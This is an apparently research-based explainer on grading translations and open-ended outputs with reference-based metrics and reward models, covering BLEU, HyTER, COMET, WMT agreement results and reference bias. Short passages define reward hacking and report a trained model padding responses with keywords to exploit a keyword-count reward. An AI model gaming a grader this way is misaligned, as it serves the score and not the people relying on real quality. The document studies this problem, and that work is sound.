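# Reward models for tasks with several correct outputs

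## Why some tasks have more than one correct output

A reward model scores another model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is simplest when a task has one right answer, as in arithmetic. But two people can translate a sentence, interpret a poem or write a story differently and both do it well.

The French question "T'es fatigué, toi?" has several good English translations, including "Are you tired?", "You tired?" and "What about you, are you tired?" The literary translator Daniel Hahn used it in *The Observer* to show how much a translator has to decide. Victoria Livingstone retells his example in a passage quoted by the blog languagehat (2025) in *More on AI Translation*. The form of *fatigué* shows that the person addressed is male. *Toi* is the informal "you", and in the text Hahn was translating it marks a change, since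 the characters had spoken more formally to each other until then. English has only one "you", and its adjectives have no gender, so a translator can either leave out these details or convey them another way. "You tired, mate?" conveys both that the person is male and that the tone is familiar, but it also sounds British.

An input's valid set is all the outputs that competent judges would accept for it. A grader, which is any person or program that scores outputs, must handle every output in that set.

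### Where the plurality comes from

A task often has more than one correct output because the same meaning can be worded in different ways. Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count these wordings in *HyTER*. Their annotators typed in alternatives for short phrases and then combined the phrases into longer ones. For the Spanish "primer ministro", an annotator might enter "prime minister", "PM", "premier" and "head of government". "El primer ministro italiano" can then become "the Italian premier" or "the premier of Italy", and the same two patterns work for the other three titles, so four Spanish words have at least eight English versions. The choices multiply over a whole sentence. For 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words, a single annotator produced a median of 1.5 million English versions per Arabic sentence and 5.2 million per Chinese one. When Dreyer and Marcu pooled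 the work of all the annotators, the medians rose above 20 billion.

Some of those billions are poor English. Three English speakers read 1,836 of the versions, chosen for their closeness to real translations. By a lenient test, which required only one of the three to accept a version as grammatical, 90% passed. More surprisingly, the sets were still too small. When Dreyer and Marcu checked translations that other people had made independently, these were often missing from the set. The number of edits needed to turn a translation into the nearest listed version averaged 19% of that version's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. About half of the edits were minor, such as adding or removing an optional "the" or changing "that" to "this". So nobody can list every valid translation of an ordinary news sentence, even with hours of work on each sentence.

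Other differences between good translations come from trade-offs. In the passage at languagehat, Livingstone and a colleague had to translate a televised notice on water pollution that began "Imagine water pollution as rubber duckies", over a picture of thousands of yellow ducks. The colleague, who came from Mexico City, found the literal "patito de hule" bizarre as a central image, because the toy is an icon in the United States but not for her audience. As Livingstone remembers it, they settled on "juguetes", toys, which reads more naturally but loses the ducks shown on the screen. Researchers at Google proved in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) that accuracy and naturalness trade off against each other, and demonstrated it on the systems entered in the 2024 round of WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. They recommend plotting each system's accuracy against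 its naturalness, because a single score doesn't show which of the two a system gave up.

Correct translations sometimes contradict each other. In the reverse of Hahn's example, "Are you tired?" can be translated into French as "Tu es fatigué?", which addresses a man informally, or "Vous êtes fatiguée?", which addresses a woman formally. They can't both be right about the same person, but without context each is a fair translation. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes equivalent wordings from cases like this one, where the source leaves out a gender, tense or number that the target language requires and the translator has to supply it. More context can settle the choice for a sentence in a letter, but a line in a poem may have no further context.

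Readers also differ in taste. One may enjoy the briskness of "You tired?" while another finds it curt, though both would accept it as correct. In a survey of work on human ratings, Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, notes that raters' culture and experience can lead to drastically different preferences. If half the raters love a version and half dislike it, the average is a middling score that none of them gave.

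The reasons a task has more than one correct output call for different remedies. Collecting more expert translations helps when different wordings are equivalent, but it does very little when the choice is a matter of taste, because somebody has to decide whose preferences count. A trade-off needs at least two scores, and an ambiguous source needs its context.

A task with several correct outputs still has wrong ones. Livingstone also recalls a machine translation of "HIP's asthma program", where HIP stood for Health Insurance Plan. The Spanish version said "asma de la cadera", asthma of the hip, which no reading, trade-off or taste makes acceptable. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026), a study of English and Greek, treats each expert translation as a high-quality version rather than the one ideal version. It still uses 1,850 test items that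 each pair an expert translation with a variant containing a deliberate mistake. Even a large set of valid outputs is a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>96</sup> strings of 24 words, so a trillion good translations would be one in 10<sup>84</sup> of them.

### How training uses the score

Before a reward model is used, a translation system is usually trained to imitate human translations by making their words more probable. Probabilities must add up to one, so the valid translations of a sentence have to share them. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024), a thesis proposal, goes further and argues that this training implicitly assumes a single correct translation. That seems a little strong. If half of all translators write "Are you tired?" and half write "You tired?", a model that imitates them can learn to give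 each version a probability of one half, and the training doesn't push it to favor either.

Reinforcement learning supplies the push. The model produces several outputs for the same input, and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters so that outputs with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely, and the cycle starts again with fresh outputs. In symbols, training tries to raise

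$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where *x* is the input, *y* runs over the possible outputs, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces *y*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score. *J* is a weighted average of the scores. The way to make a weighted average as large as possible is to put all the weight on the highest item, however small its lead.

A slight unfairness in a grader matters much more in training than in evaluation. Suppose a grader gives "Are you tired?" 0.80 and "You tired?" 0.78, although competent judges think them equally good. This hardly affects a comparison of two translation systems. A system that uses each version half the time averages 0.79, and if its rival uses them in similar proportions, the ranking stays the same. But suppose the same grader supplies the reward in training, and, for illustration, that each round multiplies the odds in favour of the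 higher-scoring version by 1.02. The odds start even, reach about 7 to 1 after 100 rounds, and reach about 380 to 1 after 300, so a 0.02 difference in score has nearly eliminated a perfectly good translation. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, which stops the shift at some point but does not reverse it.

Many graders compare an output with a reference, which is an expert's own output for the same input. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) points out that a single reference can lead to low scores for valid translations that differ from it. Dreyer and Marcu converted several measures to a scale on which 0 is perfect and 100 is worst. Human judges gave human translations from Arabic an average of 5 and machine translations 50. BLEU, a score that counts words and phrases shared with a reference, gave them 60 and 69 with one reference.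 The two scales may not match point for point, but the gap was 45 points for the judges and only 9 for BLEU. With three references, BLEU gave 41 and 57, a wider gap but still much smaller than the judges' gap.

A grader like that can be useful for comparing systems but harmful as a training target. According to *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, training a system towards BLEU makes its output more natural at first, but continuing until the system overfits the score can make the output markedly less natural. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward by exploiting the grader's flaws instead of doing better work.

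An evaluator mostly wants to know which system is better over thousands of sentences, so the grader's errors on single sentences can cancel out, but training depends on comparing individual outputs for the same input. Gehrmann stresses that a metric that ranks systems well may not rank individual outputs well, and that many metrics are also poorly calibrated, so the size of a gap between two scores may mean little.

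### Why translation metrics are evidence about reward models

A metric is an automatic measure of quality. Translation has the longest record of checking metrics against human judgments, with yearly comparisons going back to 2007. Whether that record applies to reward models depends on how similar they are to metrics, and Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, argues that they do the same job. Both take a generated text and return a number that is supposed to agree with human judgment. They also fail in the same ways, for instance by favouring features that are merely correlated with quality.

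By 2016 researchers were using translation metrics as rewards, but the word-overlap metrics of the time led models to produce disfluent text that scored well. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem. The metric BLEURT appeared in 2020, was tested in the WMT comparison, and served as a reward model in 2021. Work on training language models from human feedback then developed largely separately from this research.

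To measure the separation between the two fields, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers a year from each for 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field per year. Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in papers on reward models were to other work on reward models. The method was crude because it counted a cited paper as metrics research only if its title or abstract contained the word "metric", and so missed evaluation papers that used other terms. Gehrmann advises caution about the exact figures, but the trend was stable when he varied the sample, and the papers also clustered by conference.

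Gehrmann then tested a translation metric on RewardBench-M, a benchmark for reward models. Its translation part tests whether a model can pick which of two translations human judges rated higher, so guessing would be right about half the time. The RewardBench-M paper had reported that models struggled with the harder pairs and called for more sophisticated methods, but it had not tried a translation metric. Gehrmann used CometKiwi, a 2022 metric that scores a translation from the source text alone. It has 550 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the language models it was compared with.

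| Percentage correct on the harder pairs | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71 | 62 | 59 |
| English to German | 61 | 69 | 68 |
| Chinese to English | 77 | 76 | 59 |
| English to Chinese | 80 | 79 | 86 |

CometKiwi was clearly the best grader for translation into Chinese and came within a point of the best for translation into German, but it lost badly in both directions into English, where it did little better than guessing. These results show that the reward-model researchers had overlooked a serious competitor, but not that metrics are better graders in general. Both language models date from 2024, so the results don't indicate how today's much stronger models would do.

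In a second test, Gehrmann prompted language models to decide whether a source article supported a summary. A metric trained on human judgments of the same kind beat all of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two models gave the same verdict 89% of the time, compared with 73% agreement between human raters. Gehrmann takes this as a sign that the models rely on similar features of the text. If so, getting a second model's verdict adds less than one might hope.

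Metrics and reward models are only partly alike. A metric usually covers one task, whereas a general reward model must also judge matters such as whether a chatbot should have refused a request, which depends on the policies of the company that runs it. Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods but stay separate, partly because a measure becomes less reliable once everybody optimizes for it. Translation is also easier to grade than fiction, because the source text rules out most outputs, while a prompt for a short story rules out very few. A grader that cannot score valid translations fairly is therefore unlikely to grade stories well, but success at translation doesn't show that a grader will work on other tasks.

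Researchers have proposed five main ways to grade work of this kind:

- Score an output by how closely it resembles what experts produced for the same input.
- Have experts mark the errors and deduct points for each, so that any version without errors can get full marks.
- Ask people which of two outputs they prefer, and train a model to predict their choices.
- Write down what good work must do, and check each output against the list.
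- Reward a model for covering the range of valid outputs, as well as for the quality of each one.

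## Scoring an output by its likeness to expert references

The most established way to grade a translation automatically is to compare it with a reference translation. Its main advantage is that a translator only has to write the reference once, and a program can then compare any number of outputs with it, whereas a human judge has to read each one. This matters most in reinforcement learning, which can require scores for millions of outputs.

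A reference also makes grading easier. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that judging an answer without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in it. With a reference, the grader only has to decide whether two answers match.

A good output may look nothing like the reference and so score poorly. Supporters of this method reply that collecting more references helps, because an output only has to resemble one of them and each new reference covers more of the valid outputs.

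### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 and designed it to use several references at once. For each *n* from one to four, BLEU computes a precision, the fraction of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also appear in a reference.

Precision alone would be easy to exploit. The output "year year year year year" would get a perfect 5/5 for single words against any reference containing "year". BLEU therefore "clips" the count: a word counts at most as often as it appears in any one reference, which cuts the score to 1/5 if the reference uses "year" once. Very short outputs are another problem, because "last year" may consist entirely of matching words and still omit most of the sentence. If an output has *c* words and the reference closest to it in length has *r*, BLEU multiplies the score of an output that is too short by a brevity penalty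 of *e*<sup>1−*r*/*c*</sup>. The full formula is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\ e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where *p<sub>n</sub>* is the clipped precision for n-grams of length *n*.

Suppose the reference is "She gave up smoking last year". The table gives the precision of three outputs for single words and for word pairs, first with that reference alone and then with a second one added, "She quit smoking last year".

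| Output | Words, one reference | Pairs, one reference | Words, two references | Pairs, two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year she quit smoking (valid) | 4/5 | 1/4 | 5/5 | 3/4 |
| She stopped smoking last year (valid) | 4/5 | 2/4 | 4/5 | 2/4 |
| She gave up drinking last year (wrong) | 5/6 | 3/5 | 5/6 | 3/5 |

With one reference, the mistranslation scores higher than both valid translations because only its noun is wrong, while a harmless change of verb or word order breaks up several word pairs. Adding a reference mainly helps outputs that share its wording. The second reference puts "Last year she quit smoking" ahead of the mistranslation. If BLEU used only single words and pairs, that output's score would rise from 0.37 to 0.87, and the mistranslation would stay at 0.71. "She stopped smoking last year" would still score lower than the mistranslation, at 0.63, because neither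 reference contains "stopped".

Full BLEU would give all three outputs zero, because none of them shares a run of four words with either reference and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Researchers therefore normally add up the counts over a test set before computing the score. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) estimates that when two systems differ by 3.0 BLEU points, one can be 80% confident that human judges would also find a significant difference in the same direction.

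### Covering more of the valid set

In Dreyer and Marcu's experiment with Arabic, adding two references per sentence improved BLEU only moderately. Each added reference costs about as much as the first, so this is an expensive way to improve the metric.

Dreyer and Marcu's own metric, HyTER, replaces the list of references with a network. Each path through the network is one translation, and paths share the phrases they have in common, so a modest number of phrases can encode billions of sentences. A tiny network for the smoking example might have "gave up", "quit" or "stopped" as the verb and "last year" at either end, which gives six sentences. HyTER finds the path that an output could reach with the fewest edits and divides the number of edits by that path's length. Both valid translations in the table match a path, so they need no edits. The mistranslation needs one edit in six words,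 or 17%, so it now scores worse than both valid translations.

The method penalizes correct translations that are missing from the network. "She gave up cigarettes last year" is also one edit away from the network, so it gets the same score as the version about drinking. This problem isn't rare, because independent human translations were often missing from Dreyer and Marcu's networks.

Others tried to account for the extra wordings automatically. METEOR, a metric from 2005, counts synonyms and words with the same stem as matches. In 2020, Bawden and colleagues used neural networks to paraphrase the references, which generally improved BLEU's agreement with human judges. But the gains were slight, even when people wrote the paraphrases. This suggests the shortage of references was only part of BLEU's problem.

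Today's models can cheaply write a whole reference from the source text. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, did this for the 2026 round of WMT, which included ten language pairs without human references. Seven models translated 3,277 documents under various prompts, and metrics that need no reference helped to choose one translation of each. At first the selector chose translations in the wrong language for about 145 documents, often fluent Russian or Ukrainian instead of Kazakh or Belarusian. Kanojia and colleagues removed these by adding a penalty. The quality of the finished references still depended on the selector's choices. Human judges rated them as highly as the strongest competing systems when the selector had kept a translation by a frontier model, but up to 17 points out of 100 lower when it had not.

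### Comparing meaning

*FiRE* (2026) traces the next generation of metrics to BLEU's inability to capture meaning. BERTScore, which appeared as a preprint in 2019, uses a pretrained language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word's context. Words with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. BERTScore pairs each word of the output with the most similar word of the reference and averages these similarities to get a precision. It then does the same for each word of the reference to get a recall, and combines the two numbers into one score. "Quit" can now count as similar to "gave up" without a second reference, but "drinking" can also count as similar to "smoking", since people use the two words in similar contexts. YiSi-1, a closely related metric, gives rare words more weight, so a mistake in "smoking" lowers the score more than one in "last".

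COMET, from 2020, learns from human ratings which differences matter. A neural network converts the source, the output and the reference into vectors, and further layers turn these into a score. Developers train the network until its scores come close to those that people gave. A wrong noun can therefore lower the score more than a change of verb, if the training data contain enough such cases. The dependence on past ratings is also a drawback. Lavie and colleagues report that trained metrics do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and tend to give low scores to translations into languages with little training data.

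chrF, a successful metric from 2015, scores text without using its meaning. It works much like BLEU but compares runs of up to six characters, so "smoked" gets partial credit for "smoking". It also weights recall more than precision. According to *REBEAL* (2026), researchers still widely use chrF and BERTScore to compare systems, although newer metrics had overtaken both by the 2024 round of WMT.

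### How well these metrics agree with human judges

The best recent evidence for using references comes from WMT25, the 2025 round of WMT. Lavie and colleagues compared dozens of automatic graders with human judges on fourteen language pairs that had references by professional translators. For single segments, which were mostly paragraphs, they checked whether the grader and the human judge preferred the same one of two translations or both saw a tie. For whole systems, they checked whether the grader and the judges agreed on which system was better, and with similar certainty.

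| Grader | What it compares the output with | Agreement on segments | Agreement on systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | reference | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | reference | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER, with reference | source and reference | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| TASER, without reference | source | 0.499 | 0.833 |
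| Sentinel | nothing | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | source | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | source | 0.352 | 0.833 |

LLM judges (large language models prompted to grade outputs) were the best at ranking systems. They did worse on segments than metrics up to ten years old, which Lavie and colleagues call surprising. The segment results matter more for a reward model, because training compares outputs for the same input.

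The old metrics have a real but small lead. YiSi-1 agreed with the judge on about 56% of pairs. Sentinel, which reads only the translation and is meant to expose tests that are too easy, agreed on 49%, slightly more than GPT-4.1. If a grader scores below Sentinel, either it uses the source text poorly or the test measured its skill poorly. For most languages, the ranking also uses only the first of two sets of human ratings, and judges sometimes disagree.

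The comparison also mixes up two differences, since GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are different models from YiSi-1 and also had no reference. The developers of TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to grade translations, entered it both with and without references. The reference raised its agreement on segments from 0.499 to 0.549, almost level with YiSi-1, and its agreement on systems from 0.833 to 0.846. The trained metric MetricX-25 also improved on both measures when it had a reference. These gains support the use of references more strongly than YiSi-1's first place does, because the underlying model stayed the same.

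Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons why the older metrics did so well. The organizers deliberately chose difficult texts, the segments were longer and fewer than in earlier years, and the translations varied more in language and quality. The organizers also used chrF to choose the segments for human rating, keeping the half on which the systems' outputs differed most in their characters. This may have suited metrics that count shared characters or words.

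Developers had also trained some translation systems on the newer metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that had probably been trained this way, COMET-22's agreement on systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while YiSi-1's hardly changed. So part of the older metrics' advantage over COMET came from developers no longer training systems on them. That part could disappear if the older metrics became popular rewards again. The older metrics also depend heavily on good references. YiSi-1's agreement on systems was 0.163 lower for languages with weak references than for those with strong ones, while GPT-4.1's was only 0.030 lower.

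The segment result did not hold in 2026. The Tencent Hunyuan team reprints part of the official WMT26 ranking in *Hy-MT3* (2026), covering eight language pairs. The segment measure was new and correlates the difference between two translations' automatic scores with the difference between their human scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.736 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.735, both without references. COMET-22 scored 0.610, chrF 0.601 and BERTScore 0.496. YiSi-1 is not among the reprinted results. The LLM judges also led on systems, but by much less, with 0.924 for Gemini and 0.890 for chrF.

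Better judges are probably part of the explanation. A grader built on Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, reached only 0.510 on the same WMT26 segments, well below chrF. But conditions had also worsened for metrics that rely on references. WMT (2026) announced that its references would be corrected machine translations or synthetic ones, whereas professionals had written the references for earlier rounds from scratch. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, note that the human raters also judged several translations of a text together for the first time. WMT26 therefore shows that a strong judge without a reference can beat chrF with a mediocre reference. A good reference may still help a strong judge, as TASER's results from the year before suggest.

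### References as rewards

Reinforcement learning with references began with tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check whether the final answer matches the answer key. Su and colleagues extended it to exam questions in medicine, law, economics and dozens of other subjects. They took multiple-choice questions written by experts, removed the wrong options and had a model write free-form answers. A simple matching rule could verify answers to only 45% of these questions.

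Their solution was a verifier, a language model that sees the question, the reference and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. They could use that verdict as the reward, but they also tried a "soft" reward based on the verifier's confidence. If *p*(1) and *p*(0) are the probabilities that it assigns to the two verdicts, the soft reward is

$$r = \frac{p(1)}{p(0)+p(1)}.$$

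A response that the verifier considers 70% likely to match gets 0.7, so the model being trained gets some credit for a partly right or unusually worded answer. Su and colleagues trained a small verifier with 7 billion parameters on 160,000 verdicts from a model ten times larger. They then used it to train another model of 7 billion parameters, with these results for one training algorithm:

| Training method | Correct answers (%) |
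|---|---|
| No further training | 15.0 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 23.1 |
| Reward for word overlap with the reference | 20.3 |
| Reward for an exact match | 24.2 |
| Reward from the verifier's verdict | 27.3 |
| Reward from the verifier's confidence | 31.2 |

Word overlap did worse than exact matching, probably because any extra words in a correct answer lowered its reward. Exact matching rejects valid wordings, and training on more questions with it made the model worse. As the training set grew from 20,000 questions to 100,000, accuracy fell from 26% to 17% with exact matching but rose from 31% to 35% with the verifier.

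The case for soft rewards is less settled. Su and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper that soft rewards beat plain verdicts with all three training algorithms they used. The 2025 version included a different algorithm, REINFORCE++, and soft rewards gave no advantage with it. Soft rewards also need a well-calibrated verifier. When Su and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model without the special training as the verifier, accuracy fell to 11%, below its starting level. They think the small model assigned low probabilities to correct answers even when its verdicts were right.

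The large model that supplied the verifier's training data also graded the final tests, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's grading tendencies. Su and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on 500 answers and found strong agreement, which makes this less worrying. A more serious limitation is that the reference answers averaged about four words. A question with such a short answer usually has one right answer that can be worded in different ways, so the verifier only has to recognize equivalent wordings. Su and colleagues leave longer and more complex references to future work.

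*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies references to open-ended requests, where responses can run to many paragraphs. It compares a response with keywords from the reference rather than with the whole text. A language model first lists the key points that a response should cover and picks out the reference's keywords for each. These keywords make up about 15% of the reference. The content reward for a key point depends on how many of its keywords the response uses in the same order as the reference. The same language model also writes small programs that check features of style such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

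The method of counting keywords strongly affected the results. Jiang and colleagues find the longest sequence of keywords that the reference and the response have in common, and divide its length by the number of keywords in whichever text has more. If the keywords for one point are "sunlight", "scatters" and "blue", a response that uses each word once, in order, gets 3/3, and one that goes through the list twice gets 3/6. When they instead used the percentage of keywords present, the model learned to write long, padded responses that contained as many keywords as possible, and its average result on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

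The full method did better than the alternatives. The same model of 3 billion parameters averaged 23.8 with BLEU as the reward, 28.3 with a language model that checked responses against written criteria, and 28.8 with a reward model trained on preferences. The ranking was the same for a larger model. In 2025, Chang and colleagues had presented BLEU as a surprisingly effective reward for following instructions. Here it improved greatly on the untrained model's 9.6 but was the weakest of the serious options. GPT-4o-mini, rather than human experts, wrote all the references, and language models also graded several of the benchmarks. The results therefore show that a model can learn efficiently from another model's responses, which is easier than learning what a range of human experts would accept.

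Extra references made little difference. Jiang and colleagues used three references per request and gave each key point the highest score it earned against any of them. This averaged 31.1, compared with 30.7 for a single reference. A likely reason is that a few keywords leave most of the wording free, so a second reference has less to correct. However, a response that makes different points from the reference gets a low content reward, even if those points are just as good.

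## What goes wrong when one expert's answer becomes the target

A reference becomes an answer key when the grader treats it as the only correct output. Suppose a sentence has four equally good translations, A, B, C and D, and experts choose them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An expert picked at random writes the key, and an output earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. A model that always gives A earns 0.4 on average. A model that varies its translations exactly as the experts do earns

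$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30.$$

Training therefore pushes the model to give A every time, although the other three translations are just as good. The experts as a group would also average 0.30 if scored against each other's keys, so the trained model outscores them without translating any better.

Partial credit doesn't solve this. If the model gives translation *i* with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, experts choose *j* with probability *p<sub>j</sub>*, and *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the credit that *i* earns against key *j*, the average reward is

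$$\sum_i q_i \Big(\sum_j p_j\, s_{ij}\Big).$$

This is a weighted average of the numbers in brackets, so training again favours putting all the weight on the largest. A different scoring rule can change which translation gets the weight, but all of it still goes to one translation unless there is an exact tie.

More references help somewhat. If an output counts as correct when it matches any of *k* references by independent experts, translation *i* succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>:

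| References | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.65 |

Ten references bring A and B almost level, but A still leads by 0.02, which is enough to eliminate B eventually.

The result is worse when one expert writes all the answer keys. If that expert always chooses D, then D gets a reward of 1 and the other translations get 0, so the model converges on a translation that nine experts in ten would not have chosen. Because D is a good translation, the habit shows only over many sentences. If the expert addresses every stranger as *vous*, the model will learn to do the same, even in sentences where *tu* would have been equally good.

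### Habits that translators share

Choosing the expert at random removes individual quirks but not the habits most experts share. Translators, for example, tend to follow the word order and sentence structure of the source more closely than someone writing freely in the target language would. Researchers call the result translationese. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (Freitag, Grangier and Caswell, 2020) tests whether references written this way favour systems with the same habit.

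They used 1,997 English news sentences from WMT 2019 and asked linguists to rewrite the existing German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. A milder instruction, tried first on 100 sentences, had produced only minor changes. One headline read "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The ordinary German translation keeps the English order, while one of the rewrites starts with the churches' problems and ends with the bells.

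Freitag and colleagues then compared three translation systems. The first had learned only from sentences paired with their translations. The other two also used text originally written in German. One used it to train a second model that polishes the output, and the other used it to create extra training pairs by translating the German into English. Both techniques make the output more natural.

| System | Human rating (0–100) | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, rewritten reference |
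|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 84.5 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| With polishing | 86.1 | 34.6 | 12.7 |
| With back-translation | 87.8 | 37.9 | 12.9 |

Scoring against the ordinary reference ranked the worst system first. Scoring against the rewritten one gave the right order, but the margins were too small to mean much on their own. The evidence from the seven best systems at WMT 2019 is firmer. BLEU ranked the system that human judges liked best sixth with the ordinary reference and first with the rewritten one. With the rewritten reference, it also ranked the other six in the judges' order, apart from two ties.

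The matching phrases suggest why. The winning system's most frequent four-word match with the ordinary references (counting punctuation as words) was a stock formula for "he said", which matched 28 times. A system gets such matches by keeping the English sentence structure. With the rewritten references, the most frequent matches were names and facts, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

Combining references did not remove the bias. Across all 22 systems, BLEU's rank correlation with human judges was 0.75 with two ordinary references, and it stayed at 0.75 when Freitag and colleagues added two rewritten ones. The rewritten references shared so few phrases with the outputs that they hardly changed the counts. A single rewritten reference used alone raised the correlation to 0.79. Human raters had given that reference a lower accuracy score than the original, 81.8 against 85.3, so the reference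 people rate highest isn't necessarily the best one to score against. If BLEU with ordinary references were the reward, training would favour translationese even though the judges preferred systems with more natural output.

### Human judges who see a reference

Fomicheva and Specia (2016) concluded in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* that people often fail to look past the wording of a reference. They took 100 machine translations of Chinese news sentences, and had four professional English translations of each sentence. Four groups of five judges rated the machine translations. Each group used a different professional translation as its reference, and scored from 1 to 5 how much of the reference's meaning each machine translation expressed. Another five judges compared the machine translations with the Chinese source.

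Judges whose reference was "But all this is beyond your control" gave the machine translation "But all this is beyond the control of you" an average score of 3.4, while judges whose reference was "However, you cannot choose yourself" gave it 2.0. Over all 100 translations, the group averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.74. Judges who shared a reference also agreed slightly more often. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.197, compared with 0.163 for judges with different references.

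Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017), in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*, reanalysed these data and found that the original confidence intervals were too narrow, partly because Fomicheva and Specia had resampled the data without replacement and in samples that were too small. The corrected intervals for the two kappas overlapped.

Their second objection is weaker. They point out that individual judges with the same reference differed by up to 0.97 in their average ratings, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest groups. But an average across five judges should vary much less than a single judge's average. Given the spread within the groups, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 between the highest and lowest of four group averages, so the reference probably did make some groups stricter. That matters little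 for comparing outputs if a group is equally strict with all of them.

Ma and colleagues also ran a better test, in which professional translators corrected each machine translation, producing a reference that differed from the output only where the output needed fixing. Crowd workers then rated the outputs against either the corrected version or an ordinary reference, with at least 15 ratings for each. If the wording of the ordinary reference had swayed the workers, the two sets of ratings should have diverged. The two sets correlated at 0.885 for the 100 Chinese sentences and 0.854 for 70 sentences translated from English into Spanish. BLEU scores computed with the ordinary references correlated with the ratings against the corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. *REBEAL* cites this study as extending Fomicheva and Specia's finding, but Ma and colleagues concluded the opposite.

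In each language pair, one translation clearly broke the pattern. In the Chinese set, the reference contained a mistake. In the Spanish set, the source was "A straightforward man", the output was "Un hombre sencillo" (a simple, unpretentious man) and the reference was "Un hombre sincero" (a sincere man). Both translations are correct, but they mean different things. Even a careful reader who allows for different wording will mark the output down if they see only the reference, because they can't tell that the source has a second valid reading.

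### References that are worse than the output

An answer key can also be wrong, or worse than the work being graded. Researchers can check this at WMT, where experts in some language pairs mark errors in the human references as well as in the machine translations. They use MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), which scores a translation by the number and severity of its errors. *REBEAL* collects the results for 2022 to 2024.

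| Year | Translation | Rank of the reference | References with an error (% of segments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German (two references) | 1st and 3rd of 16 | 30 and 36 |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41 |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87 |
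| 2024 | English to German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 | 42 and 48 |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32 |

A reference came first in five of the six comparisons in 2022 and 2023 but in none of the three in 2024. The error percentages are less informative than they look, because they partly reflect how strict the annotators were. The English–Chinese reference of 2022 ranked first even though 86% of its segments contained errors. In 2024, the best system beat the best reference by only 0.13 to 0.43 points per segment. A minor error usually counts for 1 point and a major one for 5, so the gap was less than one minor error for every two segments.

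*REBEAL* tests how metrics respond to flawed references by planting seven kinds of error in good ones. It uses 705 segments in each of three language pairs, from English into German, Chinese and Korean. Only the reference changes, not the translation being scored. A violation occurs when the translation scores higher with the damaged reference than with the clean one. The table gives the percentage of violations for five metrics, the last three of which were trained on human ratings.

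| Error planted in the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | xCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Words left in the source language | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole segment in a third language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Translation of a neighbouring segment instead | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbouring segment added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "Not" added or removed | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
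| Names replaced by other names | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

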